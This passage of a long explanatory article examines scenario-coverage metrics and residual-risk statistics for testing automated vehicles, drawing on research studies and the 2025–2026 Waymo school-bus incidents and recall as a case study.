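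Broad scenario categories can also inflate coverage scores. De Gelder and colleagues warn that two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would be enough for 100% time coverage. Errors in the program that detects scenarios can raise the score too, because a moment counts as covered even if the detected scenario did not happen. Using several scores together provides some protection. For example, adding rare categories can raise time coverage, but it makes high tag coverage harder to reach, because engineers then need examples of each new category with every tag.

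### What the score leaves out

A tag coverage score can't show gaps in conditions that no tag describes. None of the 18 tags in the motorway study describes weather, light or the road surface, so tag coverage would have been the same if all the footage had been recorded on sunny afternoons. The researchers expect real applications to need more tags and categories.

A fixed list of parameters also does not easily describe both an empty road and a crowded junction, because the number of road users varies. Mühlenstädt and Bause represent each scene as a graph, with road users as points and relations such as "following" or "oncoming" as links, and look for small, typical patterns within it. This works for any number of vehicles, but people still have to define the patterns. They also tried a neural network that places similar scenes close together, which avoids hand-made patterns but makes it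 less obvious what a gap in coverage means.

Simulation can leave out the part of the driving task that would cause a failure. If a simulator gives the driving software a pedestrian's exact position, a test can cover "pedestrian at night" without checking whether the cameras would detect the pedestrian. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners, who described shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to reproduce. They said a simulator may be good enough for testing how a vehicle plans its path but unsuitable for testing perception. One also noted that a neural network can behave differently after engineers compress it to run on a vehicle's smaller computer.

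A vehicle can also pass a test by luck. Li and colleagues describe a vehicle that joins a main road while another approaches at the same speed. If both keep their speed, they collide only when their distances from the merge point differ by at most 2d, where d is the length of the danger zone on either side of that point. If d is 5 m and each distance is chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 100 m, a vehicle that ignores all other traffic passes 81% of the time. Such a test covers "merging with traffic", but passing it is almost no evidence that the vehicle can merge safely, much like passing a unit test that has no assertion. Li and colleagues recommend tests that the vehicle will fail unless it changes its speed.

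### Does higher coverage find more failures?

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, distinguishes three meanings of coverage: how much of the scenario space the tests explored, what share of the dangerous scenarios they found, and what share of the system's weaknesses they revealed. Cell coverage measures only exploration. A team could find every dangerous cut-in within its chosen parameter ranges and still miss weaknesses that other cut-ins might expose.

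Hawkins and Alexander tested whether exploration helps find faults. They built a simple simulated car that had to reach a target on a randomly generated road map, and planted seven faults in it, one at a time. They described each map by three distances, including the one from the start to the target, and divided each distance into six levels, which gave 216 cells. The coverage-guided method generated 20,000 maps and ran only those that filled a new cell. A random method was given the same computing time and ran every map it generated.

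The guided method covered about 80% of the cells and the random method 36%, but both found all seven faults. Individual guided maps did slightly better, revealing 5.05 faults on average, compared with 4.50 for random maps. Two faults that affected only overtaking appeared more often in guided runs, by 16 percentage points, probably because longer routes gave the car more chances to overtake.

The experiment had little room to show a large advantage over random testing, because the researchers had chosen faults that were easy to trigger and random testing found them all. Even with no planted fault, about a third of runs ended in an accident, which made it hard to tell what had caused a failure. In a further experiment, coverage varied between about 38% and 68% and explained only 17% of the variation in how many runs failed (r² = 0.17), although the share of failing runs does not measure how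 many kinds of fault a test suite exposes.

Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, used the more realistic CARLA simulator. Their tool generated encounters between two vehicles at a T-junction, with 12 combinations of routes and eight environmental factors, such as fog and road friction, each divided into six bins, giving about 20 million combinations. The tool preferred the bins it had used least for each factor and did not try to cover every combination. It triggered about as many planted faults as random generation did, but Tahir and Alexander report that it taught them much more about the vehicle's weaknesses in extreme conditions. Such knowledge may be valuable to developers but is harder to measure than a fault count.

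Neelofar and Aleti looked for correlations between coverage and failures in two existing collections of simulated tests, with 28,964 and 5,639 scenarios. They placed the scenarios on a two-dimensional map, using the features that best separated failures from passes, and measured how much of the feasible area each sample of 2,500 scenarios covered. Coverage correlated moderately with the number of failing scenarios, but the correlation was not statistically significant. The area the failing scenarios occupied correlated strongly with their number. This is not surprising, because the researchers varied the share of failures in each sample from 5% to 75%, and more failures will usually occupy more area. Testers also can't calculate that area until they have the test results.

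These studies neither establish nor rule out that higher scenario coverage finds more distinct failures. Part of the difficulty is counting distinct failures. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of DoppelTest, a test generator that produced 52 accidents in 330 scenarios. Only four were distinct, and the rest repeated them with irrelevant changes to other vehicles. Many simulated accidents are also not the tested vehicle's fault. In a manual analysis of 192 accidents from another generator, AV-Fuzzer, other vehicles had caused 151.

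### When one test doesn't represent its neighbours

Both cells and boxes rely on the assumption, which Hawkins and Alexander state explicitly, that every situation in a cell triggers the same faulty behaviour. Li and colleagues argue that current driving software often lacks the regularity that testing methods need.

The first, rationality, means that software that passes a hard test also passes easier ones of the same kind. If a vehicle copes with a cut-in that leaves a 10 m gap, it should also cope with one that leaves 15 m. Without rationality, testers can't concentrate on the hardest cases and assume the rest are safe.

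The second, determinacy, matters more for coverage. If a vehicle completes a manoeuvre from one starting state, it should also complete it when a test starts from any intermediate state of that manoeuvre. Suppose a vehicle starts 60 m before a junction, slows down and passes through safely. A second test that starts the vehicle 30 m before the junction, with the same speed and traffic as at that point in the first test, should end the same way. If it doesn't, a tester can't treat the states the vehicle passed through in the first test as covered.

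Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most lacked these properties. They conclude that testing can't currently give strong enough guarantees for essential properties of autopilots, and recommend designing autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start. The results show that filling more cells isn't enough on its own, because a passed test may not represent even very similar situations. They don't show how common the problem is in commercial vehicles, whose software is usually closed.

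### Deciding which simulated scenarios count

Newer simulators use world models, AI models that generate traffic and camera images in response to what the tested vehicle does. A tester may ask for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and get a daytime scene with only vehicles. The simulator may also produce a crash that could not happen on a real road. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose counting a condition as covered only when the scenario contains it and is admissible as evidence:

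valid coverage = requested conditions with admissible evidence / all requested conditions.

An admissible scenario must be plausible and must not be a duplicate or the result of a simulator error. If a tester requests ten conditions, the simulator produces eight, and six have admissible evidence, a score based on requests is 100%, but valid coverage is 60%.

The researchers made 360 requests to the DriveArena simulator, using two driving programs, and got 304 complete runs and 56 partial ones. In one group of 15 requests, the driving program never responded, so counting requests as tests would have included 15 in which the software did not drive.

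They also compared rules for choosing 100 events from a pool of 1,219 that another simulator had produced. The pool contained 230 valid failures, 299 other dangerous but valid events, and 690 artifacts, such as emergency stops at a break in the simulated road.

| Rule for choosing 100 events | Coverage | Valid failures | Artifacts or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.6% | 15 | 55 |
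| Highest coverage | 24.3% | 17 | 58 |
| Highest risk score | 9.2% | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov | 22.9% | 99 | 0 |

Selecting scenarios by coverage alone gave almost the same mixture as the pool itself, which was 19% valid failures and 57% artifacts, because an artifact fills a coverage bin as well as a valid failure does.

Selection by coverage did better on a second pool, which the researchers had constructed from valid failures, duplicates and artifacts. It found all six kinds of failure, one more than random selection, but fewer valid failures (47 compared with 71). WM-Cov found 76 valid failures of all six kinds and selected no artifacts.

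WM-Cov's perfect record of avoiding artifacts is partly due to its selection rule, which penalised events with high artifact scores. The events had already been run and scored for how likely they were to be artifacts, whereas a team with a new simulator would first have to produce reliable scores. When the researchers checked the labels on 141 events, the check matched every artifact label but only 41% of labels overall, mainly because of disputes over which failures were duplicates. The number of distinct failures therefore remains uncertain even with this method.

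### Deciding when coverage is enough

A safety framework proposed through the United Nations for approving automated vehicles requires test scenarios to cover the operational design domain adequately. WM-Cov suggests stopping when recent tests add little valid coverage and reveal no new kinds of failure, and the estimated failure rate is precise enough. The user must choose the limit for each criterion. A levelling-off in coverage or new failures can also mislead, as it did in fuzzing.

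Song and colleagues interviewed practitioners from nine companies, most of them large vehicle manufacturers, in six countries. The practitioners said they decided when they had tested enough using a mixture of preset requirements, coverage figures, mileage targets and engineering experience, and that time and money also limited their testing. They had several ways to extend their collections of scenarios, such as adding situations from road data, but none named an established method for telling when coverage was sufficient.

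Nine interviews can't show that no company has such a method, especially as the researchers recruited seven participants through existing contacts. But the published research has not settled the question either, and de Gelder and colleagues leave the choice of suitable thresholds to future work. One interviewee, a system analyst with nine years in automated driving, used formal diagrams to connect test evidence to safety claims and still found it difficult to define "safe enough".

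## The risk that remains after full scenario coverage

Suppose a team has tested a vehicle in every scenario on its list and fixed every failure it found. Anyone deciding whether to put the vehicle on public roads still needs to know how likely it is to crash. Safety engineers use the term "residual risk" for the probability of harm that remains after testing.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the remaining risk is unknown even at 100% coverage. A coverage score describes which parts of the scenario space the tests exercised. The risk also depends on how often the vehicle meets each part in traffic and how often it fails there, which the score doesn't include.

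### The probability of failure per scenario

Zhao and colleagues propose estimating the probability of failure per scenario (pfs), which is the chance that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it will meet in use. A "failure" can be a crash, a near miss or any other event the assessor cares about. If the scenarios fall into separate categories,

pfs = Σ wᵢpᵢ,

where wᵢ is the share of category i in real driving and pᵢ is the probability of failure within it. Multiplying pfs by the number of scenarios per mile gives a risk per mile. The table applies the formula to one vehicle in two towns, with made-up figures.

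| Category | Failures per million scenarios | Share of driving, town A | Share of driving, town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 10 | 95% | 94% |
| Cut-in | 100 | 4.9% | 5% |
| Animal on the road | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| All scenarios (pfs) | | 24 per million | 114 per million |

The vehicle's tests and coverage are the same in both towns, but it fails almost five times as often in town B.

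Testers can estimate pfs by drawing scenarios at random, in proportion to how often they occur on the road. They can also test each category separately and weight the results by how often that category occurs. Test generators usually favour difficult cases within a category, so testers have to correct for that too. If a generator produces very small gaps 20 times as often as they occur in real traffic, a failure at such a gap should count one twentieth as much.

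Either way, someone has to know how often each kind of scenario occurs, and roadworks or new roads can change those frequencies. The simplest calculations also assume that scenarios are independent of each other and that the probability of failure stays constant. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) describes similar difficulties with ordinary software, where developers of a new product often can't predict how people will use it. Coverage is easier to calculate partly because it doesn't require this information.

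### Testing by category and testing at random

In partition testing, software engineers divide the possible inputs into categories and test each category. Scenario-based testing works in much the same way. Driving ordinary miles is closer to random testing, because the scenarios depend on the traffic the vehicle happens to meet.

If a program fails on a share θ of its inputs, n random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. If testers instead divide the inputs into categories and run nᵢ random tests in each category i, where the failure rate is θᵢ, the probability is 1 − Π(1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, studied when the second probability is larger.

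For example, a program might have two categories of input, a common one with 99% of the inputs and a rare one with 1%. The table gives the probability that 100 tests find a failure.

| Where the failures are | Random tests | 50 tests in each category | 99 common, 1 rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common category only, 1% of its inputs fail | 0.630 | 0.395 | 0.630 |
| Rare category only, 10% of its inputs fail | 0.095 | 0.995 | 0.100 |

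The even split wastes half its tests on inputs that never fail if the failures are in the common category, but if they are in the rare category, it puts 50 tests where random testing would put about one. Categories help only when they isolate the faults and testers give the faulty category extra attention, and nobody knows before testing which row of the table applies.

The last column divides the tests in proportion to the size of the categories. Chen and colleagues report a proof that, under certain conditions, this is the only division that does at least as well as random testing wherever the failures are. But here it raises the probability of finding the rare failures only from 0.095 to 0.100.

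Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, compared random testing with testing by category on simulated programs whose inputs fell into many categories. In their variations on an earlier simulation, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as testing by category, and in one case 32 random tests matched 25 chosen by category. Making the inputs within a category behave more alike helped surprisingly little. The advantage came from extra tests where failures were likely, so they recommended concentrating on suspicious code, such as routines written by the least experienced programmer or changed late in the design.

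*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argues that some of the published conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing are incorrect. Hamlet and Taylor considered categories essential for detecting catastrophic failures, which may be too rare for random tests to find, but they objected to treating passed category tests as evidence that the program is reliable.

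### Finding a failure and reducing the risk

The probability of finding a failure is itself a stand-in for what people want from testing. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, compared methods by how often the program still fails after developers have fixed what the tests found. By this measure, a method that is more likely to find a failure can rank below one that is less likely to.

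Suppose the program in the table has both faults. The common fault causes failures on 0.99% of inputs and the rare one on 0.1%. Assume that developers completely remove a fault after the first failure it causes, without introducing a new one.

| Method | Probability of finding any failure | Expected failure rate after fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tests in each category | 0.997 | 0.60% |
| 100 random tests | 0.67 | 0.46% |

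The even split almost always finds a fault, but usually the rare one. Random testing finds nothing a third of the time, yet on average it leaves the program safer because it is more likely to find the fault that users would encounter most often.

Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Finding many such faults may hardly reduce the risk. But this counts all failures as equally serious, and a rare failure that kills someone matters more than a common one that scratches a bumper. Frankl and colleagues suggest applying the model separately to failures of different severity.

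Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither scenario-based testing nor mileage-based testing is always better for driving. If a fault is confined to one of n categories and each category gets the same number of tests, scenario-based testing does better when that category makes up much less than 1/n of real driving. If the fault can show up anywhere, as a perception error might, scenario-based testing does better only if its scenarios trigger the fault more often than ordinary traffic does.

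### The rule of three and fatal crashes

Passed tests can put a limit on the failure rate if they are representative of real use. If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 representative scenarios without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the vehicle fails in fewer than about 3 in 1,000.

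Hamlet and Taylor made a similar calculation for partition testing, which they consider about as good as random testing for this purpose. Passing one test in each of 100 categories gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses. To be 99% confident of less than one failure in a million uses, a tester needs about 4.6 million representative tests without a failure, and even a clever choice of categories does not make up for that difference.

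*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to automated vehicles. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. That would take 100 vehicles 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A single death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The next table gives the paper's figures for more demanding claims and less severe events.

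| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives a vehicle that really is 20% safer an 80% chance of passing.

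The times depend on the size of the fleet. According to a message in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. At that rate they would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But putting that many cars on the road amounts to releasing the product, and the test was meant to help decide whether to release it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers also needed other methods, including simulation and scenario tests. According to Zhao and colleagues, the industry came to favour scenarios because proving safety by mileage was too expensive and risky.

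Testing by scenario can greatly reduce the amount of driving needed if most driving is harmless. Suppose that only one scenario in 1,000 could lead to a fatal crash. A team that tests only those scenarios needs a thousandth as many trials to establish the same limit on the overall rate of fatal crashes. But the tests provide no evidence that the other 999 are harmless. The team has to justify that in some other way, and the scenarios it tests must still be representative of those that could lead to a fatal crash.

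### Checking a simulator against the road

Most scenario tests run in simulators, so an estimate of pfs may describe only simulated driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing, at a chosen level of confidence, whether the estimates from the simulator and the road differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

In an invented example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The calculated confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points is 83%, short of the required 95%. The engineers improve the simulator, get 58 near misses in another 2,000 runs (2.9%), and meet the requirement.

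They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and obtain a 95% confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98%. This interval is narrow, but it describes only the simulator. The road estimate of 3.4% lies outside it and, with only 500 scenarios, is uncertain by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. The tolerance is also generous, at more than half the rate being checked.

Fatal crashes are much harder to check against road data, because a small sample will normally contain none, and a simulator that never produces one would seem to match it perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that similar failure rates can come from quite different failures. They want evidence about the simulator's physics and construction as well. Without it, engineers could adjust a simulator until it matches a small sample of road data and learn little about how it behaves elsewhere, which would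 be another instance of Goodhart's law.

### Unknown hazards and ISO 21448

The international standard ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as a camera system that doesn't recognise a person in unusual clothes. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle may drive. They look for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and road tests, and treat those they find in the same way. They must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

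*Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), a blog post by the safety engineer Phil Koopman, describes this approach as finding unusual situations, or edge cases, and dealing with them one at a time until enough are covered. That works well for a system that helps a human driver, because preventing nine mistakes out of ten is a clear gain. Koopman sees a limit for a vehicle with no driver, which has to handle nearly everything, including situations that never came up in testing. His example is a test vehicle in Australia that misjudged the distance to kangaroos because its software was designed on the assumption that an animal's feet are on the ground. A billion simulated miles without kangaroos would not have exposed the mistake.

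Koopman expects edge cases to have a "heavy tail", meaning that each kind is extremely rare but there are so many kinds that together they are a serious risk. Compare two imaginary worlds in which a vehicle meets a dangerous edge case once every 10,000 miles on average:

- In the first world there are 100 kinds of edge case, each occurring once per million miles. After 10 million test miles, a team has almost certainly seen all of them.
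- In the second there are a million kinds, each occurring once per 10 billion miles. After 10 million miles, the team has seen about 1,000 kinds. If it fixes them all, the risk falls by only 0.1%.

In both worlds the team has covered 100% of the edge cases it knows about, but surprises have practically stopped in the first, while one still turns up about every 10,000 miles in the second. Koopman therefore recommends tracking how often surprises occur, with separate figures for perception (identifying objects) and planning (deciding what the vehicle should do).

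If a vehicle drives a million representative miles without a surprise, the rule of three shows only that the true rate is probably below 3 surprises per million miles, or 300 per 100 million. At that upper limit, no more than about one surprise in 275 could be fatal if the vehicle is to match the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, even if it never caused a death in any other way. The limit is too low if the team waits for a million miles without a surprise and counts only those miles. The team also decides which events count as new, so it can lower the measured rate by classifying surprises as events it already knew about.

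*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* by Koopman adds that ordinary things can combine to form an edge case. A vehicle should stop for a pedestrian who is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, let them cross and then drive on, but if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, it should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. Every object in these scenes may be well covered on its own. Retraining may also fail to fix a known case, as with the robotaxis that kept passing stopped school buses. Koopman thinks companies will need remote human assistants for a long time, but an assistant can help only if the vehicle detects that it needs help, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

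### Safe, unsafe and unknown regions

Coverage can be more informative if it includes a judgement about where the vehicle is safe. *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) introduced GUARD, a method that divides a scenario's parameter space into safe, unsafe and unknown regions without first cutting it into bins.

GUARD uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untested scenario from the results of nearby scenarios and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. In the experiments, a vehicle passed if it stayed at least 1 m from other road users. GUARD classified a scenario as safe if the predicted probability of passing was at least 70%, unsafe if the predicted probability of failing was at least 70%, and unknown otherwise.

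For example, if the predicted distance is 1.2 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, the probability of passing is about 58%, and the point counts as unknown. If nearby tests reduce the standard deviation to 0.2 m without changing the prediction, the probability rises to 84% and the point counts as safe. GUARD chooses each new test where the model is uncertain or where the predicted distance is close to the 1 m limit.

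Tu and colleagues tried the method on ten kinds of traffic scenario, such as cut-ins and merges, each with five parameters and 1,000 simulated tests. They compared it with a grid of bins and with three-way testing, which covers every combination of bins for any three parameters. "Coverage" here means the share of the parameter space that a method labels either safe or unsafe.

| Method | Coverage | Share of the true failure region labelled unsafe | Share of the "safe" region where the vehicle fails |
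|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Three-way testing | 92.4% | 22.5% | 20.9% |
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |

Three-way testing and GUARD had almost the same coverage, but GUARD identified more than twice as much of the failure region. Three-way testing labelled roughly three quarters of that region safe, while GUARD labelled about a quarter of it safe and about a sixth unknown. A stricter threshold than 70% would make the labels more cautious and the unknown region larger.

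GUARD's "unknown" covers only untested values of parameters that engineers have already chosen, so it is much narrower than the unknown hazards in ISO 21448. It leaves out a hazard such as a kangaroo if no parameter describes one. The method also assumes that safety changes smoothly from one scenario to the next, which may not be true of the irregular autopilots that Li and colleagues tested. The size of a region also does not measure how often traffic enters it. Tu and colleagues found that a more aggressive version of their driving software failed in 24.0% of the space instead of 18.5%. That is a useful warning, but developers would still need to know how often those scenarios occur on real roads to estimate the residual risk.

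### When the software or the roads change

A statistical claim about a vehicle assumes that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) objects that every software update, which may come weekly, and every change in the environment could invalidate earlier experience. The human crash rate is also hard to determine, and companies have an incentive to choose a flattering one, such as by comparing a fleet that drives in easy conditions with an average that includes dangerous ones. The risk estimate would then become a target and have the same problems as a coverage score.

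Lorenzo Strigini, a co-author of the 2025 proposal, agrees in the same discussion that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong. Strigini still finds the calculation useful because it shows what the evidence could support in the best case. Suppose a company has driven 50 million miles without a death while updating its software 50 times. If every mile counts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. If only the last million miles count, the limit is 300 deaths per 100 million miles. The company can't claim to have matched human drivers on this evidence under either assumption.

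Strigini's own approach starts with the confidence engineers have in the vehicle before it drives, based on its design and earlier checks, and calculates how much the driving should add. For very safe systems, testing can add almost nothing. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that an aircraft has one accident per billion hours, and otherwise expect one per million. After 5,000 test hours without an accident, they should be 90.04% sure. Nearly all of their confidence still comes from the earlier evidence, which therefore has to be good.

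Changes in software and roads are a problem for scenario coverage too, because a new version may fail a scenario that an old one passed. But a team can rerun a simulated test suite after every update, which it can't do with millions of road miles. Kalra and Paddock recommend addressing the remaining uncertainty with pilot projects before widespread use and regulations that authorities revise as evidence comes in.

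## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025–2026

A stopped school bus is much easier to foresee than Koopman's kangaroos. When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. In Texas, drivers must then stop and wait until the bus moves off (NewsNation, *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*). Yet robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, repeatedly passed stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026, even after a software update meant to prevent it.

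### Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street in Atlanta, to the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, learned of the incident from the media and opened an inquiry on 17 October. NHTSA knew of only this incident but judged earlier ones likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025). Waymo said the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign (*Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*).

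The news from Atlanta prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check video from its buses' cameras. Its drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The video showed 19 incidents between 19 August and 14 November (Hoodline, 2025).

In some incidents, the car drove past the first stop arm, halted abruptly beside the bus and then passed the second arm. In others, it stopped briefly and went around the bus. Children were visible in six of the videos NewsNation describes. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district said that one car had driven past "while the student was still in the road".

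The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo agreed to a recall but refused to suspend service because it believed its recent software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

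### The fix and the recall

Waymo explains the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software includes features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features began to cause the defect only after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. A car could then stop for a school bus, wrongly calculate that it was in the way, and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

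The fault came from an interaction between two parts of the software, neither of which dealt specifically with stopping for school buses. Tests of the previous version could not have revealed it.

Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated the software in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of the way, and changes how cars behave around school buses in other ways. On 2 December, Waymo's safety board decided on a formal recall after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

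In the filing, Waymo reported no collisions and linked 12 traffic citations to the defect, the last from 14 November. Austin had sent the company notices for 19 incidents by then, so Waymo may have attributed some of them to other causes.

### Incidents after the fix

Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. By mid-January the district had counted 24 such passings, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

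The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes one of these incidents in detail in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car met an oncoming school bus on a five-lane road with no central divider. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

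The car then sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, and there was no crash.

In this case the car correctly stopped at first, then started moving again because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. A simulated test could easily miss this failure if it left out the assistant or had the assistant always answer correctly.

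On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first inquiry with a recall query (RQ26006), which examines whether a company's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the correction. The agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports.

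Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny quotes this statement in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) but could not verify it. Schools were also closed for part of that time, and a citation requires someone to notice the violation. In Austin, nobody noticed the first violations until the school district checked its video.

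The query could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed. NHTSA had not announced an outcome by early December 2026.

The fix may have helped even though most incidents came after it. The defect Waymo described was on the road for about two months before the correction, whereas NHTSA's first inquiry continued for almost a year afterwards. Waymo's mileage was also growing. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it. Then 60% came after the fix, although the monthly rate fell from 10 to 3. NHTSA has kept the real totals confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates. They can conclude only that Waymo's cars still passed stopped school buses after the update.

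Waymo's robotaxis also had problems with another familiar situation, road construction. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after some drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones in Arizona and California, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

### One scenario, several ways to fail

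A list of test scenarios might cover stopped school buses with a single entry. The known incidents fit that entry but differ in where the car was, what it did and what went wrong.

| Incident | What the car did | Explanation so far |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, September 2025 | Came from a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus | Waymo said the car could not see the lights or stop sign |
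| Incidents linked to the recall, September to November 2025 | Stopped or slowed, then moved off too early | The software calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle |
| Some of the Austin videos, autumn 2025 | Passed one stop arm, halted beside the bus, passed the other | Not public |
| Austin, January 2026 | Stopped for an oncoming bus, then drove on | A remote assistant gave a wrong answer |

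A fix that gives staying stopped higher priority addresses the case in the second row. It would not help a car that cannot detect the lights, or one whose remote assistant says there is no active school bus.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a list of questions sent to Waymo in December 2025, distinguishes passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload, one that is doing so and one that is finishing, as well as passing any bus with its stop arm out. Combining the three stages with three directions of approach (from behind, from ahead and from a side street) gives nine combinations. Adding three yes-or-no features, such as whether another vehicle hides the lights, would raise that to 72. Testers could count each combination separately in a scenario coverage score.

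Waymo seems to have been collecting data on such differences after its first software changes. The company said in a statement to FOX 7 Austin that it had worked with the school district to record "various light patterns and conditions" and had seen "material improvement" (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*).

Listing a scenario, and even fixing a fault in how the cars handled it, did not ensure that they would handle its variants correctly. Waymo has not published its coverage figures, so the case does not show that the company met a coverage target and then failed. Outsiders don't know which school-bus tests it ran before August 2025, or whether it had any target for them.

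### What Waymo has published about validation

The recall filing says that Waymo released the correction after "successful validation" but does not describe the tests or the standard they had to meet. In its December questions, NHTSA asked Waymo for this kind of information, including every test and simulation related to the incidents and the metrics and criteria Waymo used to judge the results.

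On its public safety page, Waymo says it uses the methods set out in its Safety Case to decide whether its system is ready for the road. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The page treats crash statistics as a check after the fact, which is sensible because a company has to decide whether to approve new software before that software has a crash record on the road. But readers can't tell from the page's crash figures whether the tests of a particular update covered enough kinds of school-bus encounter.

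### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. The company's latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas, up to June 2026. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives the percentages, and Smart Cities Dive reports the rates behind the overall result.

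| Source | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Waymo | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
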